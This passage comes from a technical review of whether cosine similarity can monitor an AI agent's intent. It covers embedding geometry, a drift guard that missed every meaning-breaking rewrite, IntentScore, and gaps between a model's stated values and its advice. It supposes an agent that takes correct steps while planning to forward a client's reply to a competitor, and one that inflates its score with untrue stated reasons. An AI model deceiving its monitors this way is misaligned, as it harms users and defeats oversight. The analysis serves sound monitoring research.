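Training may still settle on one version, depending on its penalty for large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

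minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

X is a table showing which users consumed which items, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of XA are the user vectors, and the rows of B are the item vectors. Penalizing ABᵀ doesn't fix the scale of these vectors, because rescaling leaves the product unchanged. Penalizing XA and B separately does fix it and leaves only a rotation undetermined, which doesn't change the cosine. Steck and colleagues add that a unique cosine isn't necessarily the one that best reflects similarity.

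When the penalty applies only to the product and the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, using shorter vectors, and found that different permitted scalings produced very different patterns of similarity between the items. Their proofs cover only linear models. The researchers expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they don't demonstrate this.

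Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training method. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, most rescalings violate the requirement. For example, tripling the first coordinate of (0.707, 0.707) stretches the vector from length 1 to length 2.236. Normalising after training does not undo a rescaling, because shortening (3, 1) and (3, -1) to length 1 leaves their cosine at 0.8.

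Bouhsine's proof that the unit-length requirement rules out every rescaling does not work in every case. If two films have the vectors (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, -0.707), multiplying their first coordinates by 1.225 and their second by 0.707 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Dividing the user vectors' coordinates by the same numbers preserves the predictions. A third film at (1, 0) would prevent this rescaling, because its length would become 1.225. A real model has many items pointing in many directions, so Bouhsine's conclusion should usually hold even though the proof does not.

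Steck and colleagues' proof applies to linear recommendation models with a penalty on the product. Bouhsine agrees that their warning also applies to other recommendation models trained on dot products without normalisation. According to Bouhsine, CLIP and the sentence-transformers family of text encoders normalise during training, so intent scores built on them should avoid the free scaling. Activations inside a language model lack this protection, because training does not normally require the angles between them to be meaningful. Neither paper proves how serious the problem is for these activations.

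Normalising vectors during training does not guarantee that their cosine measures intent. Training only shapes the angles to suit the pairs it uses, although Bouhsine writes that the scores of sentence-transformers "reflect genuine semantic relationships". In Parupudi's study, the embeddings of E5-Mistral-7B were crowded together even though the model was trained with a cosine objective. Tacheny found that e5-base, another encoder trained to compare texts, gave 82.6% of sentence pairs a cosine of at least 0.8. Even if the angles are unique and well spread, an encoder trained on paraphrases has learned to recognise paraphrases, which is different from recognising intent.

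### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the average embedding μ from every embedding. In the example with a shared component of length 2, it removes m and leaves two unrelated texts with a cosine of about 0 instead of 0.8. A related method removes only the part of each embedding that lies along the direction of μ:

e′ = e − (e · μ̂)μ̂, where μ̂ = μ / ‖μ‖

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) tested both methods in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. They estimated μ from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and rescaled the corrected vectors to length 1. Removing the mean direction clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed it for none. The sample favours the method, because they added more encoders with long mean vectors after seeing that these benefited most.

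They also tested whitening on five encoders. Whitening centres the embeddings and then rescales them so that every direction has the same variance:

e′ = Σ^(−1/2)(e − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Length of μ | Mean subtracted | Mean direction removed | Whitening |
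|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | -5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | -0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | -1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | -0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | -0.05 | -0.64 |

For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between random texts equals the squared length of the mean embedding μ, which is about 0.72 for e5-large-instruct and 0.04 for MiniLM-L6. Removing the large shared component from e5-large-instruct improved its benchmark score by less than one point, which fits the earlier calculation that a shared component distorts cosine values more than their order.

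Centring with an average computed from Wikipedia does not remove the topic of a particular task, because that average covers many topics. A developer could instead compute μ from texts about the same task. In the microwave example, "open the microwave" was (5, 1) and "close the microwave" was (5, -1). Their average is (5, 0), and subtracting it changes their cosine from 0.923 to -1. Ren and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the sample covered the different intents evenly. Centring also has no effect on the free scaling that Steck and colleagues describe.

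Whitening cancels an arbitrary rescaling of the coordinates because it gives every direction the same variance. But it also magnifies directions that hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that the leading directions account for 66% to 69% of an embedding's squared length before whitening and 9% to 27% afterwards. This shift may help explain the losses in the table.

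Whitening can also change a study's conclusions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) examines tests that use cosines to detect associations in embeddings, such as those linked to gender or age. In 20 tests on two encoders, whitening made four results statistically significant at the usual 5% level and made three others lose significance. One measured association fell from 1.47 to 0.15. An intent score could therefore depend heavily on whether the embeddings are whitened, though these results don't show which version is correct.

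### Replacing the cosine

The measure "recos", which Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes, keeps the dot product but changes what it is divided by. When the dot product is positive, the formula is

recos(a, r) = (a · r) / (a↑ · r↑)

The arrows mean each vector's entries are sorted from smallest to largest. The denominator is the largest dot product that any reordering of the entries could produce, so recos is 1 whenever ranking the entries by size gives the same order for both vectors. In Ai's example, (1, 5.5, 2, 4) has a cosine of about 0.98 with both (1, 8.5, 2, 4) and (2, 5.5, 1, 4). Recos is 1 for the first, whose entries have the same ranking, and 0.98 for the second.

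Ai compared the measures on 11 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Recos agreed better with human ratings in 71 of the 77 combinations, but the average Spearman correlation, multiplied by 100, rose only from 65.83 to 66.12. CLIP had the largest average gain, 0.96 points.

Recos is never lower than a positive cosine, because its denominator is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The agent with the opposite intent and a cosine of 0.8 would still score at least 0.8. Unlike cosine, recos also depends on the choice of axes. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 0.8 on both measures. After a rotation of 45 degrees they become (0.707, 2.121) and (-0.707, 2.121), and recos rises to 1 while the cosine stays at 0.8. Rank-based measures also depend on the axes, and if training doesn't determine the rotation, there is no reason to treat one set of axes as the right one.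 Ai acknowledges that the meaning of a shared order is unclear when the axes don't correspond to identifiable properties.

Other measures use the vector lengths that the cosine discards. *Magnitude Matters* (2025), another paper by Parupudi, proposed two of them and reported smaller squared errors than the cosine's on paraphrase and inference tasks. In his larger comparison, both ranked pairs slightly worse than the cosine on crowded encoders and about equally well on the others. Fitting an increasing function to each measure's scores removed most of the differences in squared error, so the earlier gain came largely from how the scores were scaled.

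Li and colleagues propose a way to correct for the nuisance content. A language model rewrites the agent's text to remove its intent but keep its topic, and the developer subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's. In the example with lengths 1 and 3, the opposing agent's text has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference and a perfect rewrite would have a cosine of 0.949, so the difference is 0.8 − 0.949 = −0.149. The agreeing agent's difference is 0.64 − 0.569 = 0.071, so it correctly ranks above the opposing agent. Li and colleagues do not report a test of this method, and it depends on the language model removing the intent without changing the topic or style.

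## Whether the score separates right actions from wrong ones

The calculations so far show how a cosine can mislead. To measure how often it does, a developer has to score cases whose right answer is already known. Frias did this for the cosine checks that developers use in agent software to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, whether an answer is correct, or whether one document repeats another.

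### Negation keeps the words, paraphrase replaces them

A writer can usually reverse an instruction by adding or changing one word, but has to replace almost all of its words to paraphrase it. For example, "Never ask the owner before deleting any files" reverses "Ask the owner before deleting any files" by adding one word, while the faithful paraphrase "Get permission from whoever owns the documents, then remove them" keeps only the word "the".

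Frias measures this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. The reversal shares seven of eight words with the original, an overlap of 0.875. The paraphrase shares one of 16, or about 0.06. In the audit's texts, naturally worded reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases had about 0.06. Weakening "must" to "should" or changing a quantity also leaves most words unchanged.

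Word overlap is therefore a form of nuisance content that favours the reversal over the paraphrase.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* using SONAR, a sentence encoder. In the original 44-word sentence, additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98. The negated sentence scores higher, perhaps because it adds one word instead of two. This is a single example, and any small edit to such a long sentence would probably leave the cosine high.

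### How a test set can invert the result

If a developer tests an encoder with naturally written reversals and faithful paraphrases, the reversals will overlap a lot with the original and the paraphrases will overlap little. Frias simulated this design with nine encoder configurations on two tasks, comparing ten reversals with ten paraphrases each time. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase, which gives an AUROC of 0.000. The AUROC was at most 0.040 in the other five.

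An AUROC of 0 looks like proof that the encoders cannot represent negation, but it isn't. Imagine an encoder whose cosine is 0.6, plus 0.3 times the word overlap, plus 0.05 if the two texts agree. With overlaps of 0.7 and 0.1, it gives these scores:

| | Same decision | Opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Low overlap | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the natural test set, texts that overlap heavily with the expert's reference but make the opposite decision score 0.81, while texts that overlap less but make the same decision score 0.68. The wrong text always scores higher, so AUROC is 0. If the developer compares only texts with the same overlap, the right text always scores higher and AUROC is 1. Both tests use the same encoder.

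This mistake affected the audit itself. In an early analysis, Frias found that restating an instruction moved its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing it did, across all 180 comparisons. However, the reversals shared most of their words with the original, while the restatements shared few. With word overlap held constant, reversing the instruction moved the embedding further than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

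A test set can also make the cosine seem more accurate than it is. Kersting and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences from US federal regulations, sometimes preserving the meaning and sometimes contradicting or distorting it. As a baseline for their own method, they found the closest match in the regulations by cosine and used the distance to detect changed meanings. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.919. But they told the model to change the wording only slightly in the faithful rewrites and to avoid broad paraphrases, so an encoder that mainly registers wording would do well. They say some of the altered sentences may be easy cases that make the baselines look better than they are.

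### Crossing the decision with word overlap

Frias separated wording from meaning with a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which express either the same decision or the opposite one, in either similar or different words. One task concerns whether two hypotheses agree, and the other whether a rewrite still respects a constraint. Each task has ten originals and therefore 40 pairs, for a total of 80.

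Such variants were difficult to write by hand. In the first handwritten set, the average overlap within a group meant to be matched was 0.721 for one decision and 0.520 for the other. Frias replaced that set with a generated one that matched the overlap for each original, and chose the texts without an encoder.

The main result is a stratified AUROC, which compares right and wrong variants only within the same level of word overlap. The table also gives a narrower test of whether encoders can distinguish a complete reversal from a paraphrase when both have a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original. The best encoders did well on this test. Two of the encoders are named bge and mxbai.

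| Result | Hypotheses | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified AUROC, range over nine configurations | 0.490–0.808 | 0.440–0.815 |
| Stratified AUROC, median | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Stratified AUROC, encoder of the deployed guard | 0.535 | 0.440 |
| Reversal against paraphrase, bge | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| Reversal against paraphrase, mxbai | 0.895 | 0.820 |

The cosine therefore indicates a good deal about whether two instructions agree when it is computed with some encoders, and almost nothing with others. The samples are too small to rank the encoders precisely. The 95% interval around bge's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only eight of the 18 narrower comparisons were clearly better than chance.

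In every configuration, the cosine responded more reliably to wording than to the decision. When Frias held the decision constant and tested whether the cosine separated high overlap in wording from low, AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000. The size of this effect depends on the gap between the two levels. AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93 for the much smaller differences in overlap within each level.

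A good AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold either. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.84 works at high overlap and 0.65 works at low overlap, but no single threshold achieves a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right texts accepted and the share of wrong texts rejected) above 0.75. In the audit, the best threshold differed between the two overlap levels by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Frias also tried five thresholds from existing software and vendors' advice. Across 90 combinations of encoder configuration, threshold and task, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525, and it never exceeded 0.700.

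### A guard that accepted everything

The deployed system in the audit is a drift guard, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and its cosine with the original was 0.9608.

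The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites that served as controls. The broken rewrites had cosines between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, so a threshold of 0.60 rejects nothing in either group. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test answers, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on the first collection of rewrites and 0.550 on the second.

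The score did slightly worse than guessing on negated instructions, with an AUROC of 0.433 in the first collection and 0.442 in the second. It did much worse on changed quantities or units (0.160 and 0.067) and on weakened obligations (0.000 and 0.125). In the first collection, every instruction with a weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful one. The two collections contain only 26 and 30 broken rewrites, spread over several types, so each figure rests on a handful of cases. But the pattern matters for agents, because "should ask for approval" permits actions that "must ask for approval" forbids.

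Other software did better than the guard but still made many errors. The LlamaIndex evaluator that passed the yellow-sky answer accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder configuration. A filter from LangChain, another toolkit for language-model applications, removes documents it treats as redundant, and it discarded the document that disagreed in 20% to 90% of cases. Frias ran both with their default thresholds on the texts of the audit, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The developers' own tests would not have revealed the problem, because none of the four test suites Frias examined contained two texts with similar wording and opposite decisions.

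### Three repairs and a change of author

Switching to a better encoder did not fix the guard. Frias tested the guard with mxbai, the encoder that had done best in the audit, on both collections of rewrites. It scored 0.485 on the first and 0.433 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. mxbai's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90 in the table comes from texts with matched overlap, while the guard's rewrites follow the natural pattern, in which wrong texts keep more of the original words. The encoder captures useful information that a single cosine threshold does not extract.

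The second repair gave the guard the word overlap as well as the cosine. Frias fitted a formula to both numbers on the two-by-two set, so that a high cosine would count for less when it came from shared words. The formula scored 0.750 on the first collection but 0.533 on the second, which a separate authoring session had produced without access to the first. Frias had predicted that this repair would pass.

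The correction failed because wording and meaning were related differently in the two collections. In the first, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while the broken ones averaged about 0.65. In the second, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A correction that suits one author's way of paraphrasing can therefore fail on another's. A developer who had tested only on the first collection would have had good reason to think the correction worked.

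The third repair replaced the cosine with a natural language inference model, which takes two texts together and classifies whether one supports or contradicts the other. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first collection and 0.533 on the second. The 95% interval for the second figure is 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The audit's single author studied one deployed system. One language model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. No independent person carried out the separate authoring session, and AI agents critically reviewed the main claims. The audit is good evidence that such failures occur and that a badly designed test can hide or exaggerate them, but it does not establish how common they are in agent software.

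### Training the encoder on actions

The encoders in the audit learned mainly from text, so one possible remedy is to train an encoder on the distinction that the score is supposed to make. Chen and colleagues did this for IntentScore, the tool that helps an agent choose among clicks and keystrokes. It works in four steps:

1. The tool collects information about the current state: a screenshot, a description of it, the user's instruction, the agent's comment on its previous action, and a summary of the last three steps.
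2. For each proposed action, it collects a description, the code that would carry it out, the position on the screen, and the agent's stated reason.
3. Existing encoders embed the images and texts. Two small networks combine these embeddings into a state vector s and an action vector a, each with 384 entries and length 1.
4. The score is f(s, a) = (s · a) / τ, where τ is the temperature.

Chen and colleagues trained the two networks on 398,828 recorded steps from computers running Ubuntu, Windows or Mac, with labels for whether each step was correct. Training minimises the sum of two losses, numbers that measure how wrong the scores are. The alignment loss for state i is

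−log( exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aⱼ) )

The sum runs over the 1,024 actions in a training batch. The loss falls when the action recorded in a state scores higher in that state than the other 1,023 actions. A second term compares each action with all 1,024 states, and the full loss averages the two terms. Only correct steps are used as matching pairs. Most of the other actions in the batch come from different tasks, so the networks can often identify the right action by recognizing which program is on the screen.

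The margin loss makes the comparison harder:

max(0, m − f(s, a⁺) + f(s, a⁻))

Here a⁺ is the correct action, and a⁻ is either the action one step before or after it or an action that a person labelled as a mistake. The target margin m is 0.20 in the final version. If the correct action scores 0.50 and the wrong one 0.45, the loss is 0.20 − 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.15. The loss reaches 0 once the correct action scores 0.20 higher than the wrong one. Training multiplies this loss by a weight before adding it to the alignment loss.

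To measure what each change contributed, Chen and colleagues used 2,000 test pairs from tasks the networks had not seen in training. The tool passes a pair if it scores the correct action higher than the wrong one. Each version in the table adds one change to the version above it.

| Version | Wrong action from an adjacent step | Wrong action labelled as a mistake | Mean score gap, adjacent steps |
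|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss only | 86.6% | 91.7% | 0.202 |
| Margin loss | 87.9% | 93.1% | 0.213 |
| Larger margin and weight | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0.251 |
| Different encoders, larger networks | 90.2% | 92.8% | 0.309 |
| Stated reason in the action vector | 94.9% | 96.2% | 0.362 |
| Training on all three operating systems | 97.5% | 99.7% | 0.373 |

Including the agent's stated reason in the action vector produced the largest single gain on adjacent steps, 4.7 points. Chen and colleagues also reduced the influence of style by randomly deleting words from the descriptions and code during training, so that the networks would not rely on particular phrasing. On their measure of sensitivity to style, the tool scored 0.031, compared with 0.999 for a simpler classifier whose output depended almost entirely on how the text was written.

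### Two different score gaps

Chen and colleagues also report score gaps of 0.005 and 0.046 between correct and incorrect actions across the whole dataset. The larger gaps in the table, 0.202 and 0.373, come from a different comparison, which scores the correct action and an action from an adjacent step in the same state.

The figures also come from different versions of the tool. The version trained with only the alignment loss has gaps of 0.202 and 0.005. The 0.046 comes from the version with both losses and the larger margin, which has a gap of 0.251 on adjacent steps. The 0.373 comes from the final version, which has no published counterpart to the 0.046.

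The difference between 0.202 and 0.005 shows that the alignment loss trains the score to reflect how well an action fits the current screen. An action from the next step gets a lower score because it does not quite fit. A mistaken action usually fits the screen on which the agent took it, so it scores almost as high as a correct one.

This also affects how to interpret the 99.7%. In that test, the mistaken action comes from a different step of the same task, so the tool can reject it for not fitting the screen, without detecting that it was a mistake. The version with a gap of only 0.005 still passed 91.7% of these pairs. The 97.5% has a similar limitation, because the wrong action may have been correct a moment earlier or later.

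A live test avoids this problem because every action the agent proposes is for the current screen. Chen and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer tasks in which scripts check the final result. The agent proposed three actions at each step.

| How the agent chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Default choice | 45.2% |
| Random choice | 44.2% |
| The agent's language model judged its own proposals | 45.8% |
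| Score trained with the alignment loss only | 48.0% |
| IntentScore, final version | 52.1% |

The gain of 6.9 points over the default is about 25 more tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that a cosine can help an agent act correctly, since the scripts check outcomes and neither the tasks nor the agent appeared in training. Chance could easily shift the result on 361 tasks by two or three points, so the gain from the alignment loss alone is less certain. The margin loss alone may not explain the further gain in the final version, which also has larger networks, uses the stated reason differently and had more varied training.

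### Relevance, correctness and intent

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a client, and the message window is open. An action is relevant if it has to do with that window or the task, and correct if it moves the task forward. An action can be both even if the agent's intent differs from the user's.

| What the agent does | Relevant | Correct | Same intent as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
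| Attaches the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attaches last year's report by mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attaches the report so that it can forward the client's reply to a competitor | Yes | Yes | No |

The alignment loss rewards relevance, and the margin loss adds information about correctness. Neither uses labels for intent. The state vector includes the screenshot and the recent history as well as the user's instruction, so the cosine does not compare the action with the expert's intent alone.

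In one OSWorld task, the agent had to return to the document "Answer.docx". Its default proposal, pressing Alt+Tab, scored 0.401. Choosing the document from the Window menu scored 0.637 and was selected. Both actions had the same aim, but the menu was more reliable because Alt+Tab might have opened the wrong window. Later, when the agent had to type a set of answers, the tool selected a version that started on a new line. The cosine separated better from worse ways of pursuing the same intent, which is useful but different from detecting an agent with another aim.

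For an agent that shares the user's aim and sometimes makes mistakes, correctness may be all that matters. The distinction between correctness and intent matters when an agent has a reason to take correct steps for a while, as in the last row of the table. A tool trained on honest recordings has no examples to learn this distinction from.

### Successful robots and their instructions

Evidence from robotics links the cosine to success without relying on the agent's written account. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They recorded its activations as it produced actions and compared them with a separate encoder's embedding of the instruction.

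The two vectors come from different networks, so their cosine is meaningless until both are mapped into the same space. Xu and colleagues trained two small networks to do this, using eight tasks from each of four groups, and tested them on the other two in each group. The resulting cosine and the retrieval accuracy were both systematically higher for successful attempts than for failed ones. Retrieval accuracy is how often an action's vector is closest to that of the right instruction, or an instruction's vector is closest to that of the right action.

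They also followed the model through its training on robot demonstrations. Success on familiar tasks rose almost steadily, but retrieval accuracy fell from its initial 62.74% and never fully recovered. Success on altered tasks, with changes such as new objects or a different setting, closely tracked retrieval accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.943 across six stages of training. With only six stages, this means the two rankings differed by a single swap between neighbours.

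This supports the general approach, because activations that matched the instruction were correlated with doing what it asked. But a low cosine can be a result of failure as well as a sign of what caused it. For example, a robot that drops a cup then sees an unfamiliar scene, which may change its activations. Xu and colleagues also did not distinguish robots that pursued the wrong goal from those that pursued the right one clumsily, so the cosine may reflect competence more than intent.

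Xu and colleagues tested the effect of alignment directly by adding a term to a two-armed robot's training that pulled part of the model's activations towards the instruction's embedding. Average success rose from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks and from 49.5% to 71.0% under altered conditions. On new combinations of familiar objects, where the original model had often stalled or picked up an irrelevant object, success rose from 30% to 60%. Better alignment with the instruction therefore seems to help the robot do the right task, although the experiment does not show how accurately the cosine identifies the goal in a single attempt.

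### When the stated reason differs from the behaviour

IntentScore depends heavily on the agent's explanation of its action. This lets the tool distinguish similar actions taken for different reasons, which is useful if the explanation is accurate. But an agent can also get a higher score for the same click by giving a better reason that isn't true. Chen and colleagues do not report a test with false reasons, though they note that many of the remaining errors occur where the reason is missing or uninformative. No reason is stated for 41% of the recorded Ubuntu steps.

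An explanation can be inaccurate without any attempt to deceive. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares language models' stated values with the values their advice expresses. For each of 4,941 situations in which a person asks for guidance, a model first marks whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then writes the advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. Two other models identify the values expressed in the result.

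The table shows how well the stated and expressed values agreed in a sample of 500 situations. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after written reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Agreement was better than chance but far from complete. Writing out the reasoning reduced agreement for three of the four models and slightly increased it for Gemini-3-Flash. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

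The model's reasoning also did not reliably match its advice. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as stimulation, power and achievement while reasoning, then left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. A developer who embedded the reasoning would therefore get a different picture of the model's priorities from one who embedded the advice.

Rakshit and colleagues then corrected the reasoning to see whether the advice would change with it. After two rounds of corrections, agreement between GPT-4o's stated values and its advice rose only from 0.432 to 0.444. Correcting the direct reply instead raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.577. If the written reasoning had fully determined the advice, correcting it should have had a larger effect. The comparison somewhat favours editing the reply, because the software accepted or rejected each edit using the same kind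 of automatic judgement that later graded the result. Blinded human evaluators also preferred the edited replies to the originals, by a wider margin than they preferred replies based on edited reasoning.

The automatic judgement is also imperfect, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 against human labels on 240 examples (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Giving advice also differs from operating a computer, where a stated reason such as "open the menu to find the document" is narrower and easier to check against the next action. The study therefore shows that a model's stated priorities can differ from the ones it acts on, but not that the reasons IntentScore takes as input are false. Because the cosine is based partly on the agent's explanation, a high value may reflect the explanation better than the behaviour.

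## What multiplying and clipping do to the score

Developers often multiply a cosine by a constant, subtract a baseline from it or clip it at a limit before they report it or train on it. None of these steps adds information about the agent. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which of two agents scores higher, but clipping can make their different scores equal, and averaging clipped scores can reverse which agent has the higher average.

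### Where the constants come from

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe a score for image captions that compares the CLIP embedding t of a caption with the embedding v of the image itself:

CLIPScore(t, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0)

In the CLIPScore experiments, no cosine was negative, and most were between roughly 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, making scores easier to compare with other metrics. Clipping at 0 is a precaution, because a companion score uses a harmonic mean, which doesn't work with negative values. CLIPScore can exceed 1 because high values are not clipped. The factor of 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP used in the experiments, since a larger version might produce a different range of cosines.

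Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, subtract a baseline as well. Their score compares two texts piece by piece, matching each word or part of a word with the most similar one in the other text and averaging the cosines. The results occupy a narrow range, so they rescale a score x as

x′ = (x − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. Rescaling multiplies each score by 1/(1 − b) and shifts it by a constant, so that a typical random pair scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. In the earlier example, where all texts share a component, rescaling with b = 0.8 removes that component's effect exactly. Real encoders are less regular, and the researchers claim only that their rescaling makes scores easier to read.

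The multiplier can also be learned in training. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) introduces PickScore, a version of CLIP trained to predict which of two generated images people prefer. PickScore multiplies the cosine between the image and text embeddings by a number that CLIP learned. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses PickScore as one of several rewards for an image generator. It divides the learned number, about 98.9, by 26, so the reward is about 3.80 × cosine. It also sets negative rewards to 0, but this had no effect because the lowest PickScore among its trained models was 0.77, a cosine of about 0.20.

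These constants reflect the range of an encoder's output or how the encoder was trained. A different encoder needs different constants, and none of them comes from evidence about what an agent intends.

### Why a positive gain changes no ranking

Let x and y be the cosines of two agents and g a positive gain. Then

gx − gy = g(x − y)

The difference keeps its sign, so the agent that scored higher still does. AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on this order. Subtracting the same baseline from both scores doesn't change x − y, so the rescaling in *BERTScore* also preserves rankings.

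A gain doesn't make agents that follow the expert's intent easier to distinguish from other agents. Suppose the first group has an average cosine of 0.34, the second averages 0.30, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.04. The averages are one standard deviation apart. A gain of 2.5 raises them to 0.85 and 0.75, but it also raises the standard deviation to 0.10, so they are still one standard deviation apart. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is 0.76 before and after the gain.

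Any function that always rises with the cosine preserves the ranking in the same way, however elaborate it is. Frias found a program that projected embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and ranked texts by their distance there. The embeddings all had length 1, and in that case the projection achieves nothing:

1. The projection moves a vector v to tanh(√k ‖v‖) / (√k ‖v‖) × v, where k sets the curvature. If every vector has length 1, the multiplier is the same for all of them, so all the points end up equally far from the centre.
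2. The hyperbolic distance between two such points u and v depends only on the straight-line distance between the original vectors: d = (1/√k) × arcosh(1 + ½ sinh²(2√k) × ‖u − v‖²).
3. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)). Substituting this gives d = (1/√k) × arcosh(1 + sinh²(2√k) × (1 − cos(u, v))).
4. The function arcosh rises with its input, so d falls whenever the cosine rises. Ranking by the shortest distance is the same as ranking by the highest cosine.

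With k = 1, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 become distances of 1.48, 1.96 and 3.34, which changes the spacing but keeps the order. Frias also checked the result on 400 vectors and found identical rankings. The proof does not apply to encoders trained in hyperbolic space, because their vectors can differ in length. Frias regards that use as legitimate.

### What a gain does change

Multiplying the cosine by a gain g changes the cosine an agent needs to pass a fixed threshold T. The agent passes if its cosine is at least T/g, so a threshold of 0.7 requires a cosine of 0.56 with a gain of 1.25 and only 0.28 with a gain of 2.5. After rescaling with a baseline of 0.8, the same threshold requires a cosine of 0.94. A developer who copies a threshold from another project therefore also needs that project's gain and baseline.

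Gains also affect how large a difference looks. Two agents with cosines of 0.30 and 0.32 score 0.75 and 0.80 after a gain of 2.5, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.05, but the second agent's score is still about 7% higher than the first's. Subtracting a baseline does change the percentage. With b = 0.28, the scores become 0.028 and 0.056, and the second agent appears to do twice as well.

When a score is one of several rewards, its gain acts as an extra weight. *ReCAST* adds up four rewards, each multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. The table shows the average results of the paper's baseline method when one of the rewards was for rendering text correctly. HPSv2 is another model trained on human preferences. Its reward is a plain cosine, as is the reward that the paper calls CLIPScore.

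| Reward | Before training | After training | Increase | Increase in raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.271 | 0.313 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| HPSv2 | 0.195 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| PickScore | 0.773 | 0.888 | 0.115 | 0.030 |
| Text rendering | 0.129 | 0.893 | 0.764 | Not a cosine |

PickScore had the smallest increase in raw cosine, but with equal weights, its gain of 3.80 makes that increase add nearly three times as much to the total as CLIPScore's. The gains therefore weight the rewards even when a user sets equal weights. Removing them would not automatically give a fair balance, because raw cosines from different encoders aren't directly comparable.

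Standardising each reward before adding them removes the gain. If a batch of cosines has mean m and standard deviation d, then

(gx − gm) / (gd) = (x − m) / d

Standardising only the total doesn't have this effect, because the gains have already determined how much each reward contributes to it.

A gain can even reverse a ranking when another formula combines the result with a second score. When human-written captions are available, Hessel and colleagues take the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine with those references. The harmonic mean of x and y is 2xy/(x + y), which stays close to the smaller of the two. Consider two invented captions:

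| Caption | Cosine with image | Highest cosine with a reference | Harmonic mean, no gain | Harmonic mean, image cosine × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.379 | 0.720 |

A wins without the gain, because the image cosine is so much smaller than the other part that it largely determines the result. The gain gives the two parts similar ranges, and B wins. Hessel and colleagues keep the 2.5 here to give both parts roughly equal importance.

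### Temperatures and cut-offs

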